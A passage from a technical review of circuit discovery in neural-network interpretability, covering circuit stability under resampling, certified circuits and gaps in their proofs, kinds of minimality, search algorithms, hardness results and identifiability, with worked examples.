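| Greater-than | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
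| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8. Only one of the eight combinations passes.

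Surprisingly, bootstrapping changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. Over the five combinations that all three experiments cover, the average overlap was 0.43 for bootstrapped prompts, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The paper attributes this to the general mechanism being more stable than the individual edges. A bootstrapped dataset also has fewer distinct prompts, since it leaves out about 37% of the originals. But the results may not be comparable, because the experiments seem to have differed in more than how the prompts varied. For indirect objects in the base Llama model, the bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, against 15% or 16% in the other two experiments.

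A circuit that disagrees with its model on two out of three prompts is poor anyway, so its instability matters little. The greater-than circuits are better evidence of a problem, because they disagreed with the model on only 21% of prompts, yet their overlap under bootstrapping was just 0.33 to 0.42.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched each edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With the faster EAP estimate, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce these figures to about 5% and 10% of the mean. But the search then applies a cutoff, so even this small variation can move an edge near the cutoff into or out of the circuit.

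The search settings also affect which circuit is found. In the instruction-tuned Llama, six of seven configurations produced greater-than circuits with almost the same error, 19% or 20%, but one of the six had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. Whether such circuits compute the same thing in different ways is a separate question. In GPT-2 small, the researchers varied the settings and the prompts together and collected 330 greater-than circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

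Better estimates can remove some of this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes CEAP, which replaces EAP-IG's average slope with a sum over small steps, multiplying the slope at each step by the change at that step. Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1, and the output is the sum of two branches. Branch A carries x² and contributes its square, while branch B carries x and contributes 0.8x. A therefore adds 1 to the output and B adds 0.8. With many small steps, EAP-IG ranks them in the wrong order, scoring A at 0.67 and B at 0.8, while CEAP gives them 1 and 0.8. When Wu and colleagues ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

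Variation between phrasings is harder to remove because some of it comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap between circuits for paraphrased prompts, but they did not paraphrase prompts for this task, so the two results don't conflict. If a model uses different components for different templates, a larger sample will give a more precise average over the templates but won't reveal a single circuit that handles all of them.

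### Certifying components by vote

If borderline components cause much of the instability, a search could leave them out. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a procedure that works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Collect examples of the behaviour, such as 50 photographs of one kind of object or 100 prompts for one task.
2. Delete each example with probability p, and run the discovery algorithm on the rest.
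3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the algorithm selects each component.
4. Certify a component "in" if the share of runs that select it is above a threshold τ. Certify it "out" if the share that omit it is above τ. Otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the components certified as belonging to it. Since 1,000 runs give only an estimate of each share, Anani and colleagues apply a statistical test, corrected for the number of components, that gives 99.9% confidence that every certified share is above τ. The extra runs add little time because the program can score each image once and reuse the scores. One class took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary search.

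The guarantee comes from a method that Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, developed for malware detectors. An attacker can insert, delete or replace bytes in a program, and the method proves that a few such edits can't change the detector's verdict. Anani and colleagues treat the set of examples as the thing that someone might edit. Their guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

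r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For their image experiments, they chose τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. The formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1.

It is easy to see where the formula comes from by replacing one image. Each run deletes the replaced image with probability 0.6, and in those runs the algorithm sees exactly what it would have seen before. At most 40% of the votes can change. A component with 95% of the votes therefore keeps at least 55%, which is still a majority. After two replacements, only 0.6², or 36%, of the runs are sure to be unaffected, and the component's share could fall to 31%. In general, the majority survives r replacements if

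τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5

and solving this for r gives the formula.

The guarantee is strong in that the replacement can be any example. But the radius measures only how many examples change, and a radius of 1 is small compared with the changes that motivated the work. A bootstrapped set of 50 images leaves out about 18 of the originals, and paraphrasing a set of 100 prompts replaces all 100. The largest radius in the paper's main results is 59.

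### What the proof protects

*Certified Circuits* states a theorem that a component certified as inside or outside the circuit keeps that status after any r edits, but its appendix proves only that the majority vote for the component does not flip. A component needs 50% of the votes for a majority but 95% to be certified, so it can keep its majority and still drop out of the circuit.

For example, suppose a discovery algorithm selects a certain neuron unless its examples include a particular cartoon of a watch. The original set doesn't contain the cartoon, so the neuron gets every vote and the procedure certifies it as part of the circuit. If a researcher then swaps one photograph for the cartoon, 60% of the runs delete the cartoon and select the neuron, while the other 40% keep the cartoon and don't select it. The neuron still has a majority, but the procedure abstains at 60%. One edit has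 therefore removed the neuron from a circuit that was certified to withstand one edit. Real discovery algorithms rarely exclude a neuron because of one picture, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any algorithm.

Components can also enter the circuit. A component with 94% of the votes is an abstention, and a single edit may raise it to 96%. The theorem does not cover abstentions, so even if it were correct as stated, it would not support the paper's claim that the whole circuit "provably remains unchanged".

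The proof does show that every component certified in using the original examples would also belong to the majority-vote circuit on the edited ones, and that no component certified out would. The majority vote is therefore dataset-stable for these components, but the 95% rule isn't. This difference matters in practice because the proof guarantees membership only in the majority-vote circuits, which Anani and colleagues found to be much less accurate than the certified ones on all five image test sets.

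The 95% rule itself can be proved stable, but only over smaller radii. A component that every run selects keeps at least a share p^r of the votes after r edits. With p = 0.6, the guaranteed share drops to 0.6 after one edit, below the required 0.95. With p = 0.99, it stays above 0.95 for up to five edits, whereas the published formula gives a radius of 59 edits.

A high deletion probability creates a different problem when there are few examples. Anani and colleagues used p = 0.99 with 100 prompts for greater-than and for IOI-Hard, a version of the indirect object task with longer prompts. Each run then sees one prompt on average, and the chance that it sees none is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The paper does not say what the discovery algorithm returns when it has no prompts, yet the results depend on it. A component needs at least 85% of the votes, and the runs with at least one prompt provide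 only 63%:

- If the algorithm selects nothing from an empty set, no component can be certified in. The published circuits are not empty, so this can't be what happened.
- If it returns a fixed default circuit, only components of that default can be certified in, whatever the task. The certificate would then be valid, but it would be mostly a fact about the default.
- If the program draws again whenever a set is empty, the circuits are sensible but the formula no longer applies, because it assumes that every example is deleted independently. Repeating the derivation without the empty sets reduces the radius for greater-than from 50 replaced prompts to 29.

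The ordinary indirect object task and the main image experiments do not have this problem. The indirect object task used p = 0.95, which gives a radius of 9. Each run keeps five prompts on average, and fewer than 1% of runs keep none. In the image experiments, each run uses about 20 of the 50 images.

In additional image experiments, Anani and colleagues tried a radius of 59 with only 50 images. Taken literally, such a certificate would cover replacing every image of a watch with an image of a dog, so a component that passed could hardly be specific to watches. Accuracy fell, which they attribute to the discovery algorithm receiving only zero to three images per run. With 1,000 images per class, the same radius covers about 6% of the examples, and each run uses about ten. The certified circuits then did better than the uncertified ones on every image test set.

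Even a correct certificate of this kind guarantees only that the search is stable. For example, an algorithm that ignores its examples and always returns the same ten neurons is dataset-stable at every radius. Whether the circuit it returns is faithful depends on how that circuit behaves when it runs.

### Sizes and accuracies

Anani and colleagues ran their main image experiments on ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 3,840 candidate channels in the layers they examined. They searched for a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes, set all other channels to zero, and measured how often the circuit predicted the right class. They tested the circuits on ImageNet, blurred images (from ImageNet-C), familiar objects in unusual settings (OOD-CV), and two collections of difficult images (ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O). For GPT-2 small, they searched for edges with EAP-IG and tested the circuits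 on new prompts, including "shifted" prompts with added distractions.

| Test | Full model: accuracy | Uncertified circuit: accuracy, size | Certified circuit: accuracy, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83%, 70% | 95%, 34% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72%, 70% | 92%, 42% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73%, 40% | 93%, 27% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60%, 40% | 94%, 34% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93%, 70% | 98%, 42% |
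| Indirect object | 100% | 100%, 30% | 100%, 13% |
| IOI-Hard | 100% | 100%, 20% | 100%, 12.5% |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 1% |
| Indirect object, shifted | 98% | 99%, 80% | 100%, 49% |
| IOI-Hard, shifted | 79% | 85%, 30% | 91%, 30% |
| Greater-than, shifted | 100% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 0.8% |

Circuit sizes are given as shares of the candidate channels or edges. At 13%, the indirect-object circuit still has about 4,200 edges, far too many for a person to trace by hand. The greater-than circuit has about 325 edges.

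Each accuracy is for whichever of the circuit sizes tried scored best on the test data. For GPT-2, Anani and colleagues also chose the best of nine combinations of τ and p for each test. On ImageNet, they used the same 50 images per class for discovery and testing. The absolute figures are therefore probably optimistic. The comparison between certified and uncertified circuits is still informative, because the uncertified circuits had the same advantages except for the choice of τ and p.

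The gains also vary with the method and the network. The circuits in the table come from relevance scores, which use gradients to estimate how much each channel contributes to the prediction. When Anani and colleagues ranked channels by activation instead, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 20% to 36%. With a third ranking method, it raised accuracy from 24% to 28%. In a vision transformer, the best certified and uncertified circuits differed by at most about two points.

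### Accuracy above the model's own

On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model only 7%. The model's low score follows from how the dataset was built. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded images and discarded those that ResNet-50, a closely related network, classified correctly. They estimated human accuracy on the remaining images at about 90%.

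If a circuit is supposed to explain the model, a score of 94% is a bad sign. The model gets 7% of these images right and the circuit gets 6% wrong, so they can give the same answer on at most 13%. On at least 87%, the circuit is right and the model is wrong, so the circuit can't explain the model's answer. By the same reasoning, they agree on at most 27% of OOD-CV images and 83% of ordinary ImageNet images.

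A circuit might score so well because it is tested only on images of its own class. A circuit for digital watches that answered "digital watch" to everything would score 100%. Removing channels can easily make a circuit favor its own class in this way. Suppose channel W adds to the score for "watch" and channel B to the score for "bandage". On a difficult picture of a watch, W is 3 and B is 5, so the model answers "bandage". The watch circuit keeps only W and answers "watch", by 3 to 0. On a picture of a bandage, W is 1 and B is 6, but the circuit still answers "watch", by 1 to 0, as it would for any picture where W is positive.

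Some of the results fit this explanation. Accuracy rose with circuit size and then fell, which Anani and colleagues attribute to competing or spurious features in the larger circuits. Channel B is a competing feature. The gains were also largest for relevance scores, which may favour channels that support the class over channels that merely respond to the image.

ImageNet-O gives another reason for caution. Hendrycks and colleagues built it from images that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, to test whether a classifier becomes less confident on unfamiliar images. Any ImageNet label treated as correct for these images is therefore wrong, so an accuracy of 98% can't mean that the circuits detected their class. It may mean that they predict it too readily.

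Running each circuit on images of other classes would settle the matter. The paper's additional image experiments vary the scoring method, random seed, architecture, radius and voting rule, but none does this. If the watch circuit rarely classified other objects as watches, its score on ImageNet-A would be interesting because it would show that the network contains enough information to recognise watches that it misclassifies. It would still only show what the channels can do, not how the model reaches its answers.

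The language results are less open to this objection. The right name or year changes from prompt to prompt, so a circuit can't succeed by always giving the same answer. On the three unshifted tasks, the circuit and the model were both right on every test prompt, so they always agreed. On the shifted IOI-Hard prompts, the circuit was right on 91% and the model on 79%, so they agreed on at most 88%.

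### Are unstable components spurious?

Anani and colleagues think that abstention improves circuits by removing spurious components, which respond to things that often appear with the object but aren't part of it. They looked at the images that most strongly activated individual channels. For digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials. Channels that the ordinary search had included but the vote left undecided responded mainly to hands and wrists. Leaving out the undecided channels made the circuit 34% smaller and 26% more accurate.

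When the search was repeated on the other image collections, certified circuits from ImageNet overlapped more with their rediscovered versions than uncertified circuits did, except on ImageNet-O, where both kinds varied widely. This is better evidence of stability than the certificate for a single edit, because the whole set of images changed. It supports the claim that voting finds a more repeatable core.

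A repeatable core may still leave out things the model uses. If many watches in the training photographs were on wrists, the model may well treat a wrist as evidence of a watch. The wrist channel would then be part of the model's mechanism, even though wrists are not part of the concept "watch". Some random sets of photographs contain many wrists and others few, so the votes on this channel would be split and the certified circuit would leave it out. An auditor checking whether the model relies on wrists would want it included.

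The same applies to the agreement prompts that Wu and colleagues studied. A component that matters a great deal for a few templates can have a high average effect and still be left out of the circuits found on many random subsets, so the vote would end in an abstention. Certification can't distinguish such a component from noise, because both produce split votes. Patching the abstained components in the full model, on the examples where they are most active, would help to distinguish them. If patching the wrist channels with values from other images lowered the model's confidence in "watch", those channels would belong in an explanation of how the model recognises watches.

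## What it means for a circuit to be minimal

A full network always matches its own behavior, so it passes every faithfulness test and robustness check, but it is useless as an explanation because it leaves nothing out. Researchers therefore look for small circuits and often call the ones they find "minimal", a word that can mean several things. In the example below, a circuit that is minimal in one reasonable sense has five components, although one would be enough.

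Every kind of minimality depends on a faithfulness predicate, a yes-or-no test Φ that the researcher fixes before the search. Φ(C) might be true if the KL divergence between circuit and model stays below 0.1 on a set of prompts, or if a verifier proves that C is input-robust. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it is faithful and has at least one breaking point, meaning a component whose deletion makes the circuit unfaithful.
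- It is locally minimal if it is faithful and every one of its components is a breaking point.
- It is subset-minimal if it is faithful and there is no smaller faithful circuit inside it.
- It is cardinally minimal if it is faithful and no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) introduced quasi-minimality in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* because they wanted a property that a search could reach with little computation.

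### Four kinds of minimality in one small network

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the differences with a network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. It combines its six components by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal.

| Component | What it computes |
|---|---|
| v1 | x₂ |
| v2 and v3 | x₁ |
| v4 and v5 | x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| v6 | x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0 |

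Anything XORed with itself is 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x₂. Under zero patching, a component outside the circuit contributes 0, which doesn't change an XOR, so the circuit outputs the XOR of the components it contains. Φ requires this output to equal x₂ on all four inputs.

The six components have 64 subsets, and a subset can output x₂ in two ways. It can include v1 along with both or neither of v2 and v3, and both or neither of v4 and v5, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 subsets. Or it can leave out v1 and include exactly one of v2 and v3 and exactly one of v4 and v5, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. That gives 4 more. All other combinations output 0, x₁ or x₁ ⊕ x₂. Including v6 doesn't change the output, so each of these 8 subsets is faithful with or without it, for a total of 16 faithful circuits.

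| Property | Circuits that have it | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | all the faithful circuits, including the full network |
| Locally minimal | 8 | the faithful circuits without v6 |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | {v1}, {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4}, {v3, v5} |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | {v1} |

Quasi-minimality rules out no faithful circuits here, because each has at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful. Local minimality rules out only the circuits with v6. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal because deleting any one component changes the output, but it isn't subset-minimal because its subset {v1} is also faithful. The four pairs are subset-minimal because deleting one member changes the output to x₁ or x₁ ⊕ x₂, and deleting both changes it to 0.

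The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} is locally minimal by Hadad and colleagues' definition, which concerns only single deletions. Without v2, for instance, it outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂. They give it as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, because v2 and v3 can be deleted together. A correct example is {v1, v6}, which can lose v6 but not v1.

### Deleting one component at a time

The greedy search used for the certified circuits tries to delete each component once. In the XOR network, it deletes only v6, because deleting any one of the other five components breaks the circuit. The search therefore returns those five, whatever order it tries the components in.

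A second pass through the components sometimes yields a smaller circuit. Suppose a model outputs the sum of three constants, p = 2, q = −1 and r = 5, and the circuit's output has to stay within 1 of the total, 6. The search keeps p, because deleting it would leave 4. It then deletes q, which leaves 7, and keeps r, because deleting r as well would leave only 2. The first pass therefore returns {p, r}. A second pass can delete p, because r alone gives 5.

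A search that repeats its passes until nothing changes always ends with a locally minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues' binary search is much faster but guarantees less. It puts the components in a fixed order, which defines a sequence of circuits with the first component deleted, the first two deleted, and so on. The full network satisfies Φ and the empty circuit is assumed to fail, so somewhere in the sequence a circuit that satisfies Φ must come right before one that fails. The component whose deletion causes that failure is a breaking point. The search finds one quickly by halving the range at each step.

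| Search | Tests of Φ for n components | For 34 neurons | For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges | Guarantee for any Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 6 | 15 | quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | n | 34 | 32,491 | faithful |
| Repeated greedy passes | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 595 | 528 million | locally minimal |

Hadad and colleagues prove that one greedy pass reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, but later deletions may change which components are breaking points. A search with a weaker guarantee can still return a smaller circuit. If binary search tries the XOR components in the order v6 to v1, it returns {v1, v2, v3} after two tests, while the greedy search returns five components. In the opposite order, binary search returns the whole network.

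The greedy searches get stuck when components cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues show this with a network that outputs max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Deleting either of the first two terms changes the output, so the search keeps both, although deleting them together would leave x, the correct output. They then add more cancelling pairs, and still no component can be deleted alone, so the greedy result can be larger than necessary by any amount.

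Tests on published circuits can have the same limitation. The minimality test of Shi and colleagues also removes single edges, so a circuit could pass it even if it contained pairs of edges whose effects cancel.

### How a monotonic predicate prevents this

A predicate is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR predicate is not monotonic, because {v1} passes and {v1, v2} fails. If Φ is monotonic, one greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit, as Hadad and colleagues show with a short proof by contradiction:

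1. Suppose the search returns C, and there is a smaller faithful circuit C′ inside it. Choose a component c that is in C but not in C′.
2. When the search tried to delete c, its current circuit D still contained all of C, because the search only ever deletes components. It kept c, so D without c must have failed Φ.
3. But D without c contains C′, which is faithful. By monotonicity, D without c must pass Φ, which is a contradiction.

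By the same reasoning, local minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent when the predicate is monotonic. If a faithful circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit, removing some single component would also leave it faithful.

Subset-minimal circuits can differ in size. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if component a is on or if components b and c are both on. The input turns all three on, and zero patching a component turns it off. The requirement that the circuit output "yes" is monotonic because turning on more components never changes a "yes" to a "no". A greedy search that tries a first deletes it and then has to keep b and c. A search that tries b first ends with {a}. Both circuits are subset-minimal, but only {a} is cardinally minimal, and the order in which the search tries components determines which one it returns.

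### Blocking sets and hitting sets

To find a cardinally minimal circuit, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. A set of components is a blocking set if a circuit that leaves them all out can't be faithful. In the example, {a, b} is a blocking set because c alone can't produce a "yes". The others are {a, c} and {a, b, c}. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one component with every blocking set.

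If Φ is monotonic, the hitting sets are exactly the faithful circuits:

- A faithful circuit hits every blocking set, because by definition no faithful circuit leaves out a whole blocking set.
- A circuit that hits every blocking set is faithful. If it were not, no smaller circuit inside it would be faithful either, by monotonicity. Everything outside the circuit would then form a blocking set that the circuit misses.

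The smallest hitting set is therefore a cardinally minimal circuit. In the example, it is {a}.

Monotonicity also means that a single test can show whether a set is blocking, because a set is blocking exactly when deleting it from the full network breaks faithfulness. The algorithm tests all single components, then all pairs, then all triples, skipping any set that contains a blocking set already found. After each round, a solver computes the smallest hitting set for the blocking sets found so far.

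This collection may be incomplete, but adding more blocking sets cannot make the smallest hitting set smaller, so the size of that hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If the hitting set itself passes Φ, it is a faithful circuit of the smallest possible size, and the search ends. In the example, no single component is a blocking set, so the bound after the first round is 0. The second round finds the blocking sets {a, b} and {a, c}, the solver returns the hitting set {a}, and {a} passes Φ.

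Without monotonicity, the method can be badly wrong. In the XOR network, deleting any one of v1 to v5 from the full network breaks it, so the algorithm records five blocking sets with one component each. The smallest set that hits all of them is {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. It passes Φ, so the algorithm reports that no faithful circuit has fewer than five components, although {v1} is faithful. The error arises because {v2}, for example, isn't really a blocking set, since {v1} works without v2.

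### When robustness is monotonic

These guarantees apply to certified circuits only if the robustness predicates are monotonic. Input-robustness with zero patching is not monotonic, as the network with two cancelling terms shows, so the input-robust circuits described earlier are not guaranteed to be subset-minimal. They are not guaranteed to be locally minimal either, because each came from one greedy pass.

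Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for a predicate that combines both kinds of robustness, with inputs z from a region Z and patched values from inputs z′ in a region Z′. They need two conditions:

- Z′ contains Z.
- The activations reachable from Z′ are closed under concatenation. If one input in Z′ gives some components the values α, and another gives different components the values β, then some single input in Z′ must give α and β together.

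The idea of the proof is that adding a component to the circuit replaces that component's patched value with its value on z. Since z is also in Z′, closure ensures that the requirement on the smaller circuit already covered the resulting combination of values, so enlarging the circuit adds no new cases.

The closure condition is very strict. Suppose component A computes x, component B doubles A's output, and x ranges from 0 to 1. The input 0.2 gives A the value 0.2, and the input 0.9 gives B the value 1.8. No input gives both, because B is always twice A. More generally, if each layer reads only from the layer before it, the values in the first layer determine those in every later layer. Closure requires that any reachable first-layer values can occur with any reachable later values, which is possible only if the later layers are constant over Z′.

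But then the predicate is trivial, because every circuit in such a network, including the empty one, reproduces the model's output exactly. The circuit's first layer contains a mixture of values from z and z′, and by closure some input in Z′ produces exactly that mixture. The second layer therefore takes its constant values, and so does every layer after it. In an ordinary layered network like the MNIST model, the theorem thus guarantees subset-minimality only where the subset-minimal circuit is empty.

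The theorem is not vacuous when all the components are in the same layer and vary independently. For example, a model might add 3x₁ from one component and 2x₂ from another, where x₁ and x₂ can take any combination of values.

Closure is sufficient for monotonicity, but a predicate could be monotonic without it. Monotonicity can't be assumed, though, because greedy search can fail under the combined predicate in a simple layered network. Let x range from 0 to 1 in both regions, with a tolerance of 1. The first layer has three components, A₁ = x, A₂ = x and A₃ = 3x. The second has one component, B = 10A₁ − 10A₂ + A₃, which is also the output. In the intact model, the A₁ and A₂ terms cancel, so the output is 3x.

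| Components deleted | Largest gap from the model | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 10 | no |
| A₂ | 10 | no |
| A₃ | 3 | no |
| B | 3 | no |
| A₁ and A₂ | 0 | yes |

If only A₁ is deleted, its value comes from z′ while A₂'s still comes from z, and B multiplies the difference by 10. If both are deleted, both values come from the same z′ and cancel again. Greedy search keeps all four components, although {A₃, B} is faithful.

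The proof in the paper's appendix also has a gap. It assumes that each component in the circuit keeps the value it would have in an unpatched run on z, but a component that reads from a patched one has to recompute its value. This gap matters in networks with skip connections, where a component can read from the input as well as from earlier components. It doesn't matter in a plain layered network, because closure makes the later layers constant.

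Adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful even when both of the theorem's conditions hold. Suppose A computes x₁, and B computes the output, 3(A − x₁) + x₂. Both inputs range over 0 to 1, and the tolerance is 1. In the intact model A equals x₁, so B equals x₂. The pair (A, B) can take any combination of values from 0 to 1, so closure holds. The empty circuit is faithful because its output x₂′, which comes from a different input, is never more than 1 away from x₂. The circuit {B} is not, because A's value comes from a different input and the output can be as far as 3 from x₂.

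A later step of the proof mistakenly compares the circuit's output on one input with the model's output on another. This is easy to fix, because the rest of the argument works for each input separately.

None of this affects the robustness certificates. Repeated passes would also still guarantee local minimality, as long as no query timed out.

### The blocking-set experiment on MNIST

Hadad and colleagues tested the combined predicate on the 34-neuron MNIST network, searching for blocking sets of at most three neurons separately for each of 50 images, five per digit. There are 34 single neurons, 561 pairs and 5,984 triples, so one image can require up to 6,579 tests. Unlike greedy deletions, these tests don't depend on each other's results, except that some results allow other sets to be skipped. Hadad and colleagues ran 14 tests at a time, with a limit of 30 seconds each.

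None of the circuits found was smaller than the hitting set for the same image. For some images the greedy circuit was exactly as large as the hitting set, and some hitting sets passed the robustness test themselves. Binary search was the fastest method but gave the largest circuits. Greedy search took longer and found smaller ones, and the blocking-set method was the slowest.

This result is strong if the predicate was monotonic, because greedy search then found a circuit of the smallest possible size for some images. But closure almost certainly did not hold. If it had, the empty circuit would have been faithful for every image, yet the search returned an empty circuit only in the excluded case described earlier. Without closure, there is no proof that the predicate was monotonic for the other images, so their hitting-set sizes are not proven lower bounds.

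Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that a circuit is minimal either. In the XOR network, greedy search returns five components, and the hitting set contains the same five and passes Φ, but the minimum is smaller. Both methods can fail together because they start from the full network, where components that cancel each other can each look indispensable. Exact cancellation is probably rare in a trained network, but with a tolerance of 2.0, approximate cancellation is enough. For example, two neurons would both look indispensable if deleting either one alone shifted the logit by 3, in opposite directions.

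Time-outs add to the uncertainty. In practice, the greedy search tests whether the verifier finds a proof in time. This property may not be monotonic even if robustness is, because a proof for a larger circuit can take longer. If the blocking-set search counts a time-out as a failure of Φ, the lower bound could be too high. The paper does not explain how it handled this.

The verifier could check directly whether a small circuit is subset-minimal, without assuming any property of Φ, such as monotonicity. A circuit of 12 neurons has 4,095 smaller circuits inside it, counting the empty one. Testing them all would take fewer queries than the blocking-set search may need for one image. If the verifier found a counterexample for each, the circuit would be subset-minimal. It might still not be cardinally minimal, because a smaller faithful circuit could use neurons outside it. Ruling that out by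 brute force could mean testing most of the 17 billion subsets of the network's neurons.

### How hard the search is

For many of these problems, there is probably no algorithm that avoids such enormous searches. Adolfi and colleagues worked out how the difficulty of circuit searches grows with the size of a fully connected network. In the basic problem, a circuit is faithful if it gives exactly the model's output when everything else is deleted. They considered faithfulness on one given input and on every possible input.

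| Problem | One given input | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | polynomial time | open |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find at most u neurons whose deletion changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
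| Find at most u neurons that, patched from another input, reproduce that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most u neurons that overlap with every faithful circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A polynomial-time algorithm scales reasonably well as the network grows. NP-hard problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check. For example, you can check a circuit on one input by running it once. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is hard, because you have to rule out a disagreement on every possible input. A circuit that is easy to verify on a test set may therefore be very hard to verify on all inputs, and Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful in experiments fail elsewhere.

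The proof that the basic problem is hard turns the well-known clique problem into a neural network. The clique problem is to find k points in a graph that are all connected to each other. The network has one neuron for each point and one for each connection. A connection's neuron fires only if the neurons for both its end points fire. The output neuron fires if at least k(k − 1)/2 connection neurons fire, the number of connections in a clique of k points.

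For k = 3, the output needs three active connection neurons. If the graph contains a triangle, three point neurons are enough to support them, so the circuit has eight neurons including the input and output. Without a triangle, any three connections involve at least four points, so no circuit with eight neurons works. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also find cliques quickly, which is an NP-hard problem. The network has only four layers whatever the size of the graph, so keeping networks shallow does not make the problem easy.

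This network also shows how subset-minimality differs from cardinal minimality. All its connections have positive weights, so adding neurons to a circuit can only help the output neuron fire, which makes the predicate monotonic. A single greedy pass that tests each neuron once therefore finds a subset-minimal circuit, from which no neuron can be removed. Finding a cardinally minimal circuit, the smallest possible, is still NP-hard.

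Finding an approximately smallest circuit is also hard. For the smallest faithful circuit, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, and those that can come within any chosen percentage of it by using more computing time. They also rule out three kinds of efficient probabilistic algorithm, including those that give the right answer with high probability. The same results hold for the smallest set of neurons to delete or patch, and for the smallest set that overlaps with every faithful circuit. All of these results depend on standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

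Some useful questions are still manageable, such as whether deleting any k neurons from a chosen group would change the model's output. This is hard to answer in general, but for a single input the computing time grows exponentially only with the size of the group, not with the size of the network. A researcher who suspects that a few particular components compensate for each other can therefore test every combination of them. General-purpose solvers, like the one Hadad and colleagues used to compute hitting sets, also often do well on NP-complete problems in practice.

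These hardness results are about the worst case. They rule out an efficient method that works on every network, but a trained network may be much easier than one built to encode a puzzle. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They argue that ACDC, which runs in polynomial time, is unlikely to solve the hard problems and is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why circuits found automatically often contain unnecessary edges.

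The explanation is plausible, but superfluous edges are weak evidence for it, because a badly chosen threshold or a search that never reconsiders a decision would also leave them in. They also aren't limited to automated searches, since the hand-traced indirect object circuit has them too.

Redundancy is one kind of structure that might make real networks easier to search. If many different circuits can produce the same behaviour, a simple search is more likely to find one of them. The drawback, as Adolfi and colleagues point out, is that each of those circuits is then a competing explanation of the behaviour.

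## Many circuits for one behaviour

The parameters of a statistical model are identifiable if only one setting is consistent with the data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets the stated criteria. If several circuits meet them, a researcher can't tell from the criteria alone which circuit is the mechanism.

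A network with four neurons illustrates the problem. It takes two bits, a and b, and answers "yes" if its output is above 0.5. The output is p + q + r − 2s, where

- p = max(0, a − b)
- q = max(0, b − a)
- r = max(0, a + b)
- s = max(0, a + b − 1)

| a, b | p | q | r | s | Output | Circuit {p, q} | Circuit {r, s} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
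| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
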